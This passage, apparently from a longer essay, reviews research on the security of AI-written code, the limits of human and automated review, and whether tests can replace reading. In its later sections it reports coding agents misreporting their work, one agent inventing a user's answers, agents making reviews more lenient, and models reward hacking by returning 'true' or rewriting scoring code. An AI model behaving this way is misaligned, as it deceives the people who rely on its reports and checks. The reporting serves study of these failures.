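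Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, collected cases in which programmers had fixed a security flaw in an open-source Python project. For each case, they took the version from before the fix, removed the flawed feature and, without mentioning security, asked an agent to write it again. With Claude Sonnet 4, 57% of the solutions worked, but only 11.8% were also secure.

The security company Endor Labs has since tested newer models on an extended version of this benchmark, with 200 tasks in which agents are told to follow good security practice. The best secure score as of June 2026 was 24%, according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. By early September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported about 37% for Claude Fable 5.1, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reported 34.1% for OpenAI's model.

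Endor Labs tries to exclude solutions that a model memorized in training, since the repairs are public. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.4% with memorized solutions and 32.4% without them. The exclusion seems right, because reproducing a memorized fix for an old flaw is poor evidence that a model would avoid a new one. Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so low scores help its business. A rise from 24% to 37% in a few months is hardly the slow progress on security that Compagna describes.

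*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding of these tests. It is based on 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, with three tasks for each, which ask the agent to write a function, a whole file, or a large part of the project. Of the six models tested, Claude Fable 5 came first, with code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, whose Qwen model finished in the middle.

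The last column of this table is calculated from the two before it:

| Source | Model | Working | Working and secure | Share of working code that was insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 57% | 11.8% | 79% |
| Endor Labs, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Compagna, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Compagna, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | about 37% | about 57% |
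| Wu and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |
| The same test, with a reminder about security | GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 46.2% | 47% |

Language models now write code that works but is insecure much more often than code that doesn't work. Five of the six models Wu and colleagues tested wrote working code for about 90% of tasks in a single attempt, without seeing the tests. A team that merged all the working code from these tasks would have shipped mostly insecure code.

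The benchmarks' rate of insecure code, more than half, doesn't apply to generated code in general, because every task comes from a place where somebody had already found a vulnerability. Wu and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult tasks. Much of an ordinary program, such as the layout of the shop's pages, offers far fewer chances for such mistakes. The benchmarks also can't show that people would have done better. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks where the programmer who first wrote the feature had introduced a vulnerability.

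### Which flaws the models miss

Models did best at avoiding flaws that a programmer can prevent while writing the code, such as reading past the end of a block of memory. Wu and colleagues found that the six models, on average, wrote working and secure code for 34.3% of the memory tasks, 18.3% of the tasks about permissions, and 0.7% of the tasks that required the program to withhold information.

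Wu and colleagues explain that the hardest tasks depend on policies that the specification never stated. The shop's cancellation rule was also left unstated, but here an attacker could exploit a wrong guess. It is easy to guess that a shop doesn't want strangers reading its customers' orders, but not which outside addresses a server may contact. So the low score reflects both bad programming and missing instructions, and a better programmer would fix only the bad programming.

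One sentence reminding the agent to write secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2%, and its code worked almost as often as before. Two other models improved by 15 to 17 percentage points, but DeepSeek's score barely changed. A team that doesn't read its code has good reason to include this reminder. Even with it, the models still did very badly at withholding information and at refusing to contact forbidden addresses.

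An example from Wu and colleagues shows that insecure code can look ordinary. Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files from an archive. The specification said to parse each file as YAML, a common text format for settings. Kimi-K3 read 11 related files, wrote 207 lines of code, and tested its work. It found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives and added more checks. The code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether it worked but stopped none of the four attacks.

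The fault was that the code used the YAML library's default setting. With that setting, the library creates any kind of program object that an uploaded file specifies, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe setting instead. A reviewer who knew the library would probably have caught the mistake in seconds, but the line would have looked normal to anyone else. An automatic rule banning the unsafe call would also have caught it, without anyone reading the other 206 lines.

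Different models often avoid different flaws. Claude Fable 5 alone wrote secure code for 113 of the 450 tasks, while at least one of the six models did so for 198, and none did for the other 252. The increase from 113 to 198 supports Martin's suggestion of using several models, provided there is a way to identify which model's code is secure.

### Whether newer models are safer

Earlier research suggested that models were getting better at writing code but not at making it secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of generated samples failed security checks, and newer, larger models did no better.

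Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 32 models from seven companies, including three successive generations from each company. Each model attempted each of 119 small tasks 100 times, producing 380,800 programs in total. In every family, the newest generation wrote code that was both working and secure more often than the first generation did, but some of its working code was still insecure.

The improvement was also uneven. Some of the newest models from Google and OpenAI made mistakes with memory and whole numbers that their predecessors had avoided. Most models still wrote code that let attackers forge log entries by including line breaks in their input. A team that upgrades its model would therefore need to rerun its security tests, since some kinds of flaw may not have become rarer.

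These were single functions, so they are weak evidence of how a model behaves as an agent in a large codebase. But Endor Labs' results point in the same direction. If the trend continues, benchmarks from 2026 will soon look as dated as *BaxBench* does now, and a rule that people must read model-written code because it is insecure will need regular revision.

### Agents copy the flaws around them

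Agents usually add to existing code and look to it for guidance. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested what happens when that code is insecure. In real C and C++ projects, they hid a section that had once contained a memory flaw and had the agent fill it in from a short description.

Each task came in two versions with the same request. In one, similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check, such as checking that a number fits in the space reserved for it. In the other, that check was missing. A known attack was then used to test whether the agent had recreated the old flaw.

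GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. The researchers counted any solution that compiled as working, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above. The drop is still convincing because nothing else differed between the two versions.

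In a second experiment, agents built a new web service in a folder next to other services that they didn't need to use. Insecure neighbouring services reduced the share of new services that were both working and secure by only 3.4 percentage points on average. Agents seem to copy flaws mainly when they have to rely on the code around them.

Telling an agent to follow the project's existing style, which many teams would consider sensible, made the effect stronger. Warning it not to bring in bugs from existing code helped but didn't remove the problem. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own insecure code, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. So they could often recognize flaws that they had failed to avoid while writing.

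An unnoticed flaw may therefore do harm beyond its own effects, because agents can copy it into later code. This gives teams that can read only a little code a reason to spend some of that time on old code that agents often imitate. Adding a missing check there might prevent the same omission in several later changes, whereas reading a new change fixes only that change.

### Flaws in published software

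Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is the best-known attempt to count how many of these flaws reach the public, which laboratory tasks can't show. It follows public notices of software security flaws, many of which receive a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. By 24 March 2026, it had found 78 vulnerabilities since May 2025 that came from AI-written code and rated 43 of them high or critical.

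According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the system traces a flaw by starting from the change that repaired it and using the project's history to find the change that introduced it. It then checks that earlier change for a coding tool's signature, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Finally, a language model judges whether the AI-written code caused the flaw.

In one entry, the tracker links a flaw in a program called MyTube to Claude Code. Someone who had not logged in could register a passkey, which is a way of signing in without a password, and gain an administrator's powers. A reviewer would probably have caught this by asking who was allowed to register a passkey, though the code that creates one can look sound if nobody asks. A test that tried to register without logging in could also have caught it.

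The monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. People were also producing much more generated code, and more of them may have been using tools that leave a signature, so the rise doesn't show that the code was getting worse.

Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told the Register that the count of 78 cases out of 46,831 security notices was a lower bound, and that for the other cases "we could not detect AI involvement". The count therefore doesn't show that AI-written code causes fewer than one flaw in 500. Only 24% of the notices came with a repair, which the researchers need to start tracing a flaw, and many developers remove the signatures that identify code as AI-written. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code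 is more secure* gives Zhao's example of OpenClaw, a program that appears to be heavily vibe-coded. It had more than 300 security notices, but the researchers could confirm AI's part in only about 20.

Researchers can scan code for flaws instead of waiting for someone to report them. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe scanned 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools. Python had the highest share of files with a detectable weakness, at 12.1%. Scanners may flag code that no attacker could exploit, but they can also miss many weaknesses. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older test of code from GitHub's Copilot in which an automatic scanner found the expected weakness in 18% of samples, while people reading the same samples found it in 74%. This is one of the stronger results in favour of reading, although those people knew which weakness to look for.

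Models also sometimes introduce a flaw by naming a package that doesn't exist. Packages are pieces of software that other people have published for reuse, and most programs use them. If an attacker has registered the invented name, the program will install the attacker's code. Reading the new line is weak protection, because the name looks plausible and the harmful code is somewhere else. An automatic check that allows only approved packages is more reliable.

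### Compared with code that people write

Human programmers also write insecure code. One of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, for example, comes from Home Assistant, a program for controlling home devices. The original code let anyone on the network open the program's error log without logging in, even though the log could contain sensitive data.

When Claude Fable 5.1 wrote this feature, it read the project for 38 steps before changing anything. It found that files served in the usual way skipped the login check, and it wrote a version that required a login. According to Compagna, no other agent on Endor Labs' list did this. A human reviewer looking only at the original change might easily have missed the flaw too, because the code that skipped the check was in a different file.

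Anthropic is one of the few companies to have compared its model's code with its own engineers' code. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said Claude's code had been "somewhat worse" in late 2025, was "roughly at parity" by June, and would probably be better within the year. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits if people believe this, though a company trying only to impress would be unlikely to admit that the code had recently been worse. The statement describes what many of its staff believed about general quality, rather than a count of faults, and they did not all agree.

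In an independent study, *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared GitHub pull requests by people and by AI agents, using 37,623 from December 2024 to July 2025. Within 90 days of merging, 11.5% of the human changes were followed by a revert, compared with 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for an agent called Devin. The rates for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot did not differ clearly from the human rate.

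These numbers are rougher than they look because Kraishan counts a change as reverted if somebody later reverts something in the file it altered most. Some of those reverts may have undone another person's work, which could explain why the rates are so high. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports a revert rate of only 1.1% for Claude Code's commits, the individual saved changes that make up a pull request. That was 32% below the human rate, while commits by another agent, OpenHands, were reverted 34% more often than human ones.

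Kraishan also searched the new code for patterns that often indicate a security problem, such as a password written directly into a program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception among the agents at 9.5%, but its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for a human one, so it had more room for such patterns. This kind of search can't detect a missing check on who may see an order.

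*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people. The agents' changes were about as likely as people's to introduce ordinary bugs, or slightly less likely, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that changes involving AI were smaller than comparable human changes but needed more modification later. It also found that whether the AI or human changes were more secure depended on the programming language.

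Overall, agents' merged code seems to have been about as reliable as people's by 2025, with larger differences among agents than between agents and people. But merged code has already passed whatever review the project required, so maintainers may have rejected the worst code or asked for fixes. Review can't fully explain the similarity, though, because Agarwal and colleagues found that projects often merged agents' work without review in mid-2025. People also chose which jobs to give agents, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that these were mostly repetitive and clearly defined. If people kept the harder work for themselves, agents may still be worse programmers even though their merged code is about as reliable.

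### A lower fault rate can still mean more faults

Even if agents make fewer mistakes per change, a team may end up with more mistakes in total. Suppose a team used to merge 100 changes a month, and that four of them contained a fault. These invented figures show what happens when it merges eight times as many changes of the same size, matching the increase at Anthropic:

| | Changes per month | Share with a fault | Faulty changes |
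|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 100 | 4% | 4 |
| With agents, same fault rate | 800 | 4% | 32 |
| With agents, half the fault rate | 800 | 2% | 16 |
| With agents, an eighth of the fault rate | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |

If a team writes eight times as much code with half as many faults per line, it introduces four times as many faults. The fault rate would have to fall to an eighth for the total to stay the same. If Anthropic's "parity" meant an equal fault rate per line, its engineers would have been introducing about eight times as many faults as in 2024, before any review or testing.

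Whether this matters depends partly on what the extra code does. Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates how much more its engineers achieve. When it surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, the median estimate was that the model then in use had increased their output fourfold, and Anthropic thought even that was a little high. If a team produced four times the faults and four times the useful features, each feature would have the same number of faults as before. Customers might well accept that for wrong discounts, but they would be less happy about security faults, because an attacker needs only one of the 16 ways into the shop.

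Agents can also fix faults faster than people can. In April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that made one type of error a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. The number of faults in a program depends on how quickly people and agents fix them as well as how quickly they add them. But they have to find a flaw before they can fix it, so fast repair helps much more with errors that appear in a log than with flaws that don't, such as an order page that shows strangers' addresses.

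### What would settle the comparison

The most convincing test would take a few hundred ordinary tasks from a company's work and assign each at random to an engineer or an agent, so that the agents didn't just get the easy ones. The company would save each solution before anybody reviewed it and run the same hidden tests and attacks on all of them. It would then review and merge the solutions as usual and record every fault found over the following year. This would give fault rates before and after review for both engineers and agents. The company would have to repeat the test as models changed.

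Public records can't yet replace such a trial. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) examined the collections of insecure code that researchers use and found that none recorded in a usable form whether a person or a model had written each sample. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) proposes a reporting system like CVE that would link each flaw to the model version and kind of request that produced it. This would help developers find the same mistake in other programs. But to compare fault rates, researchers would also need to know how much code each model and each group of people had written.

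Companies that build coding agents already have much of this information about their own software. Anthropic measures how many lines of its merged code Claude wrote, and it has reviewed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. It could publish the number of incidents per million lines for Claude's code and for its engineers' code, separately for easy and difficult work.

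## What human readers catch, and whether a model's explanation helps

Reading code written by agents reduces its faults only if readers find them. In one experiment, reviewers found about half of the planted flaws when they knew what kind of problem to look for, and far fewer when they didn't. Many people who don't read code rely on a model to explain it, so it also matters whether they can tell when the explanation is wrong.

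### Two flaws in 160 lines

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a 160-line change to a program that registers users for a web service. Most reviewers were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the change. If a database request failed, the program copied the whole request, including the user's email address and readable password, into a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

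The researchers asked 33 of the participants just to review the code. They told the other 117 to look for security problems, and also gave 76 of those a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 117 | 54 (46%) | 73 (62%) |

Telling reviewers to think about security helped, but the checklists made no clear difference, even when the researchers had written one for this particular change. Reviewers who weren't told to think about security often said afterwards that they had been looking at other things, such as the structure of the code, or hadn't known enough to see the problem. One had assumed that somebody else would do a security assessment. The only reviewer in this group who found the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff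 about this mistake.

Wu and colleagues found that language models respond similarly when reminded about security. People and models both seem to know more about security than they apply unprompted. A team that relies on review to catch security flaws should therefore ask somebody to look for them, since an ordinary approval is weak evidence that anyone looked.

The reviewers were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, and most people who opened the experiment never finished it. A colleague who knows the program might do better. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. The study also covers only security, and reviewers may be better at noticing ordinary bugs. But 160 lines is short for agents' work. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI averaged about 670 lines per pull request.

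### Longer changes and longer queues

Reviewers seem to pay less attention to each line as changes get longer. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 merged pull requests from 261 public GitHub projects. Judging by the traces reviewers left, changes of more than 1,000 lines got about a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones. At that rate, a change of 1,200 lines would get about as much total attention as one of 300.

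Reviewsaur also found that 62% of approvals came without any comment. Some of those reviewers will have read the code carefully or discussed it elsewhere, but 509 approvals arrived faster than anyone could have read the change. When Reviewsaur compared each of 41 projects with its own past, silent approvals hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, then rose by 8.4 percentage points by 2026. The overall shares for those projects varied more, at 56.6% in 2019, 50% in 2022 and 63.8% in 2026. Reviewsaur sells a tool that quizzes reviewers about each change, so it benefits if people believe that reviewers aren't reading. It measured engagement rather than missed bugs, so it can't show how many more bugs get through in a long change.

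*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline in open-source projects for AI research. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor was submitting 2.83 times as much code. So reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more lines.

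Meta has published the clearest figures on this pressure inside a company. According to *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), the changes people merged became 105.9% longer over a year, and each developer produced 51% more changes a month. Together, these imply about three times as much code per developer (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Coding agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes. Reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

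In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026) blames some of this on old habits. Researchers had long advised teams to keep changes small and explain the reasons for them, but Houck cites a 2016 survey of 911 Microsoft developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they wanted reviewed. Houck writes for a newsletter from DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' productivity, but following this advice doesn't require buying anything. A team could tell its agents to split their work into changes of 100 or 200 lines, though someone would still have to read all of them.

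The studies at Microsoft and Google showed that finding defects was never most of what review produced. Houck fears that companies will automate review as if it only caught bugs, and will lose the shared knowledge and teaching it also provides. Adams and colleagues looked for this loss at Meta, where an automatic system called RADAR approves low-risk changes. They concluded that little knowledge was being lost so far, because those changes differ from the ones people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR handles more changes.

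### Spotting a wrong assertion

People who have stopped reading code usually read something shorter instead, such as a test, a specification or a model's explanation. The substitute helps only if they can tell when it is wrong. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers.

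An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a result lacks some required property. Each participant saw ten short functions, one at a time. Each function came with a description in English and an assertion that a language model had written. The participant could assume that the function worked, and had to decide whether the assertion described its behaviour correctly.

The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. They were equally confident either way, at about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. More experienced programmers did no better. They took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to wrongly accept one.

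The programmers rejected 49% of the wrong assertions but only 26% of the correct ones, so they weren't just guessing. Their judgments would still be a poor filter if mistakes were rare. Suppose a model writes 100 assertions and 10 are wrong. At these rates, a programmer would reject about 5 of the wrong ones and miss the other 5, and would also reject about 23 of the 90 correct ones. More than four in five of the rejections would be false alarms.

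One of the functions, `has_close_elements`, takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and should return True if any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Kaufman and colleagues give an example of a plausible but faulty assertion for it. The assertion passes if the function returned False. If the function returned True, the assertion searches the list for two numbers, `i` and `j`, that are closer than the threshold, but it requires `i != j`, so it skips pairs of equal numbers.

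That condition is supposed to stop the program from comparing a number with itself. But `i` and `j` are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list, so the assertion also skips two separate entries that happen to be equal. It has a second fault too, because it never checks whether an answer of False was right. With a threshold of 0.5, it behaves like this:

| List | Right answer | Function returns | Assertion |
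|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 5.0, 9.0 | False | False | Passes |
| 2.0, 2.0, 9.0 | True | True | Raises an error, although the answer is right |
| 1.0, 1.2, 9.0 | True | False | Passes, although the answer is wrong |

In the experiment, 76.9% of those who saw a correct assertion for this function recognized it as correct, but only 17.6% of those who saw an incorrect one recognized it as incorrect. About 14 people on average judged each assertion, so the figures for a single function are rough. For another function, which matches brackets, the result was reversed, and most people rejected the correct assertion.

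### Why explanations didn't help

Kaufman and colleagues set out to test whether comments in plain English would help people judge assertions. Some participants saw the assertion alone. Others also saw a comment that matched it exactly, or one that added conditions, left some out, or did both. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but they found no overall benefit, even from exact comments.

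People did worst with comments that left something out, judging 54.3% of assertions correctly, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference from exact comments was statistically significant. Incomplete comments also made people more confident, with an average confidence of 4.25, compared with 3.99 with no comment.

An accurate explanation can describe faulty code without helping the reader notice the fault. For example, an accurate comment on the faulty assertion for `has_close_elements` might read "if the result is True, two different numbers in the list are closer than the threshold". This describes the assertion correctly, but it also sounds like what the function is supposed to do. To notice the fault, the reader has to consider what happens when the same number appears twice, and nothing in the comment prompts that thought.

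Ten more programmers then worked through five functions each while thinking aloud, always with an exact comment. They often compared the assertion with the description part by part, which works well when a requirement is missing but less well when each part looks right. They relied at least partly on intuition in 12 of the 50 cases and got 7 of those 12 wrong. Many also tried examples that might break the assertion, though mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Trying a list with a repeated number would have revealed the fault in `has_close_elements` at once. So asking a model for inputs that could break its code may be more useful than asking it what the code does.

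The assertions and comments came from GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which are several generations old. Current models would make fewer mistakes and probably write better explanations. The participants could also only read the comments in a survey, whereas a programmer today can question a model and have it run examples. But the experiment measured how well people notice mistakes, which newer models don't improve.

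Other experiments that Kaufman and colleagues cite are more encouraging. Programmers understood code better when comments gave well-chosen background information in one experiment, and when they were given machine-verified assertions in another. A model's explanation can therefore be a good way to learn how a working program works. It is much less useful for checking whether the program works, which is how someone uses it when they approve a change based on the explanation.

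### What agents report about their own work

A reviewer in a hurry may read only the summary that an agent attaches to its change. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), the AI research organisation Transluce used 8,600 real sessions with coding agents to study how far to trust such accounts. It counted an agent as overselling if its messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the session record showed. A model judged each session, and a second challenged every verdict of severe overselling. The researchers spot-checked severe cases and reviewed the disagreements between the models.

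They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions, counting only cases that were blatant or had serious consequences. At that rate, a developer who ran ten sessions a day would see about one case per working week. In one case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a design, but its tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up an answer each time, then saved a list of the user's supposed decisions in a file that other agents would treat as final. The user found out only by asking where the answers had come from.

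Transluce also describes a milder case in which an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. The agent had good reason to expect the link to be there, and the user could check at a glance. The researchers found it harder to detect agents that misled users by omission, so they may have missed some of these cases.

For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to search 20,574 sessions, some from the same public collection that Transluce used. They found 16,118 occasions when a developer objected to something an agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. Complaints became less frequent over time, but misreporting made up a growing share of them. These numbers leave out false reports that the developer believed, which would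 be the most harmful kind for a team that doesn't read code.

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt draws on long experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose requirements, the agents often skipped the harder parts and then said they had finished. When asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically admitted straight away that they hadn't. Greenblatt had not seen them tell direct and obviously deliberate lies.

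Greenblatt also had agents review other agents' work. The reviewers did reasonably well on straightforward cases when told not to trust any existing write-up. But a misleading write-up sometimes convinced them that a task was complete, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Agents that arranged their own reviews sometimes gave the reviewer instructions that made the review more lenient. Work that involved cheating could therefore get a better review than honest work that had achieved more.

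Greenblatt gives agents unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and expects much less of the behaviour in ordinary programming. In the essay, published in April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year. Stronger models have come out since. An AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" replied to the essay on the discussion site LessWrong and did not dispute any of its particular claims.

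These findings suggest that an agent's description of a change is useful mainly as a list of things to check. Teams can get test results directly from the system that runs the tests, and they can give a reviewing agent the code without the first agent's description. Even an honest summary can omit important details. In the online shop, an agent could truthfully report that discounts now last until midnight on the expiry date and that all tests pass, without mentioning which time zone it had used.

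### What automated reviewers catch

Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught, before release, roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Cherny's claim that such reviewers catch "pretty much every bug" is much stronger, but it describes a different set of bugs. The bugs behind incidents had already got past the engineers who wrote the code and any reviews and tests that followed. They were probably harder to find than most, so catching a third of them is a real improvement.

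Anthropic doesn't give a false-alarm rate. This matters because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of those bugs, but engineers would soon have ignored it. The Claude Code team's agents vote on each finding, but Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms remain after the vote.

Models seem to be best at catching the kinds of mistake that appear in many programs. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five short functions, each with one planted textbook bug, such as a wrong rule for leap years or a list that is one item too short. It found all five bugs in every run. Four models from three companies then reviewed five functions with bugs that a reader could recognize only by knowing the subject. Some models found a given bug in every run, while others found it in only some runs or none, and the results also varied by bug.

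In another of these experiments, a function used the wrong method to estimate a rate between two known values. In all five of its reviews, Claude questioned whether the data was in order but missed the wrong method and declared the function correct. Each experiment used only five functions, and no human reviewers were given the same ones. Still, the result is consistent with the online shop example, where a model can easily spot a `<` that should be `<=` but may not be able to determine which midnight the owner meant.

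The changes that RADAR approved at Meta rarely caused incidents, as one would expect of low-risk changes. Adams and colleagues say in a footnote that experts examined the incidents by hand. The footnote is ambiguous, but the experts seem to have concluded that a human reviewer would not have detected any of them. If so, Meta lost little by not having people read those changes. That conclusion relies on Meta's own experts judging in hindsight, and it doesn't extend to the riskier changes that people still review.

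### How many faults a person adds

The case for having both a person and a model review code depends on whether they miss the same faults. Suppose there are 100 defects, and that a model catches a third of them, as in Anthropic's study. Assume that a person catches half, which is roughly what the programmers managed with incorrect assertions. The number that both miss could still be anywhere from 17 to 50:

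| How their catches overlap | Model catches | Person adds | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person catches everything the model does | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Their misses are unrelated | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| They catch entirely different defects | 33 | 50 | 17 |

In the middle row, the model misses two-thirds of the defects and the person misses half of those, so both miss one-third of the total (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). The person is equally skilled in every row but adds three times as many catches in the last row as in the first.

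This greatly affects whether reading is worth the time. If 4% of changes contain a fault, as in the earlier example, 100 faults are spread over 2,500 changes. If reading each change takes an hour, catching each extra fault takes the person about 150 hours in the first row and 50 in the last. Either is far too long to spend catching a wrong discount, but well worth it for a fault in a hospital's dosing software.

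Anthropic's study is weak evidence for the middle row, because its bugs were ones that people had missed. If a model also catches a third of the 50 defects that this person misses, about 33 remain, as in that row. But bugs that cause incidents may not be typical, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how carefully people had read those changes.

The table also assumes that people read as carefully with a model's help as without it. Suppose a clean report from the model makes the reader relax and catch only a quarter of the defects. If the reader's misses are unrelated to the model's, 50 of the 100 defects get past both (2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2), as many as a careful reader would miss alone. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* calls for controlled studies of whether AI-written changes make reviewers too trusting or too tired.

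A team can catch more faults with the same amount of reading by choosing which changes to read. Adams and colleagues describe a risk score for code changes at Meta and give an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. If a reader catches half of the faults in whatever they read, they would catch 30 of 100 incident-causing faults by reading only that riskiest tenth, compared with 50 by reading everything. Risky changes may take longer to read, but the example still strongly supports choosing what to read by risk, provided the score works as well on other companies' code.

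Researchers could measure the overlap directly by planting faults in a few hundred real code changes and having people and models review them separately. Some faults should be textbook mistakes, and others should require knowledge of the business to spot. Another group of people could see the model's comments before reviewing, to test whether the comments make them less careful. The researchers would count the faults that only people caught, the faults that only models caught, and the false alarms.

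The experiment needs planted faults because in ordinary work nobody can count the faults that every reviewer missed. Statisticians can estimate that number from how often two reviewers find the same fault, but the usual method assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated, which is what the experiment is meant to test. Anthropic could learn much of the answer more easily from its own records. It has already run its reviewer on bugs that people missed, and could now run it on old changes in which a colleague caught the bug before release.

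## Whether tests and proofs can replace reading

The main candidates to replace reading are tests and formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that the program meets a formal specification on every input. Human readers miss many faults, so a substitute can be imperfect, but it must work on code from an agent that may take the easiest route to passing the checks.

### What a passing test leaves open

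According to McCarthy, one shortcut StrongDM's agents took to pass narrow tests was to write `return true`, which makes a function return "true" whatever its input. Suppose the online shop's only discount test checks that a code expiring on 31 May still works on that day. `return true` would pass the test, but it would also let customers use every expired discount.

A second test, that the shop refuses the code on 1 June, rules out `return true`. An agent could still pass both tests with a program that refuses the code on 1 June and accepts it again on 2 June. No sensible programmer would write that, so teams have long treated a few well-chosen examples as good evidence about all the other cases. They assumed the programmer was trying to solve the general problem. The two tests are much weaker evidence about a program whose author was only trying to pass them.

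A team can sometimes test every possible input, for example by checking an expiry rule against every day of a year, but usually there are too many. A program that sorts ten whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 has 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, possible inputs. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would take more than two thousand times the age of the universe to finish.

### Random inputs and hidden scenarios

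Property-based tests replace the examples with a general rule. For the discount, the rule might be that the shop refuses a discount code on every date after it expires. A computer generates thousands of random discount codes and dates and checks the rule on each. A program that treats 1 June as a special case would fail almost immediately.

Random inputs are much worse at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one input in a million, 10,000 random inputs have about a 1% chance of hitting it, and a million have a 63% chance. Testing tools improve the odds by favouring awkward values, such as zero, empty lists and very large numbers. Somebody also has to get the rule right. If the rule mistakenly uses the time at the shop in London, code that ends the discount at four in the afternoon for customers in California will pass a million random tests.

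Held-out scenarios address a different weakness, which is that an agent can tailor its code to tests it has seen. McCarthy compares StrongDM's scenarios to the examples that AI developers hold back from training to check whether a model has learned anything general. But StrongDM's agents revise a program until it does well enough on the scenarios, so every round gives them some information about what the scenarios require. After enough rounds, a hidden scenario works much like a visible test. AI developers avoid this by saving some examples for a single final check, and a software factory could do the same.

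### Passing without doing the task

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model passes a check without doing what the check was meant to measure. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, describes a blatant example. METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to solve programming problems, and o3 replaced the code that scored its answers with code that passed every attempt.

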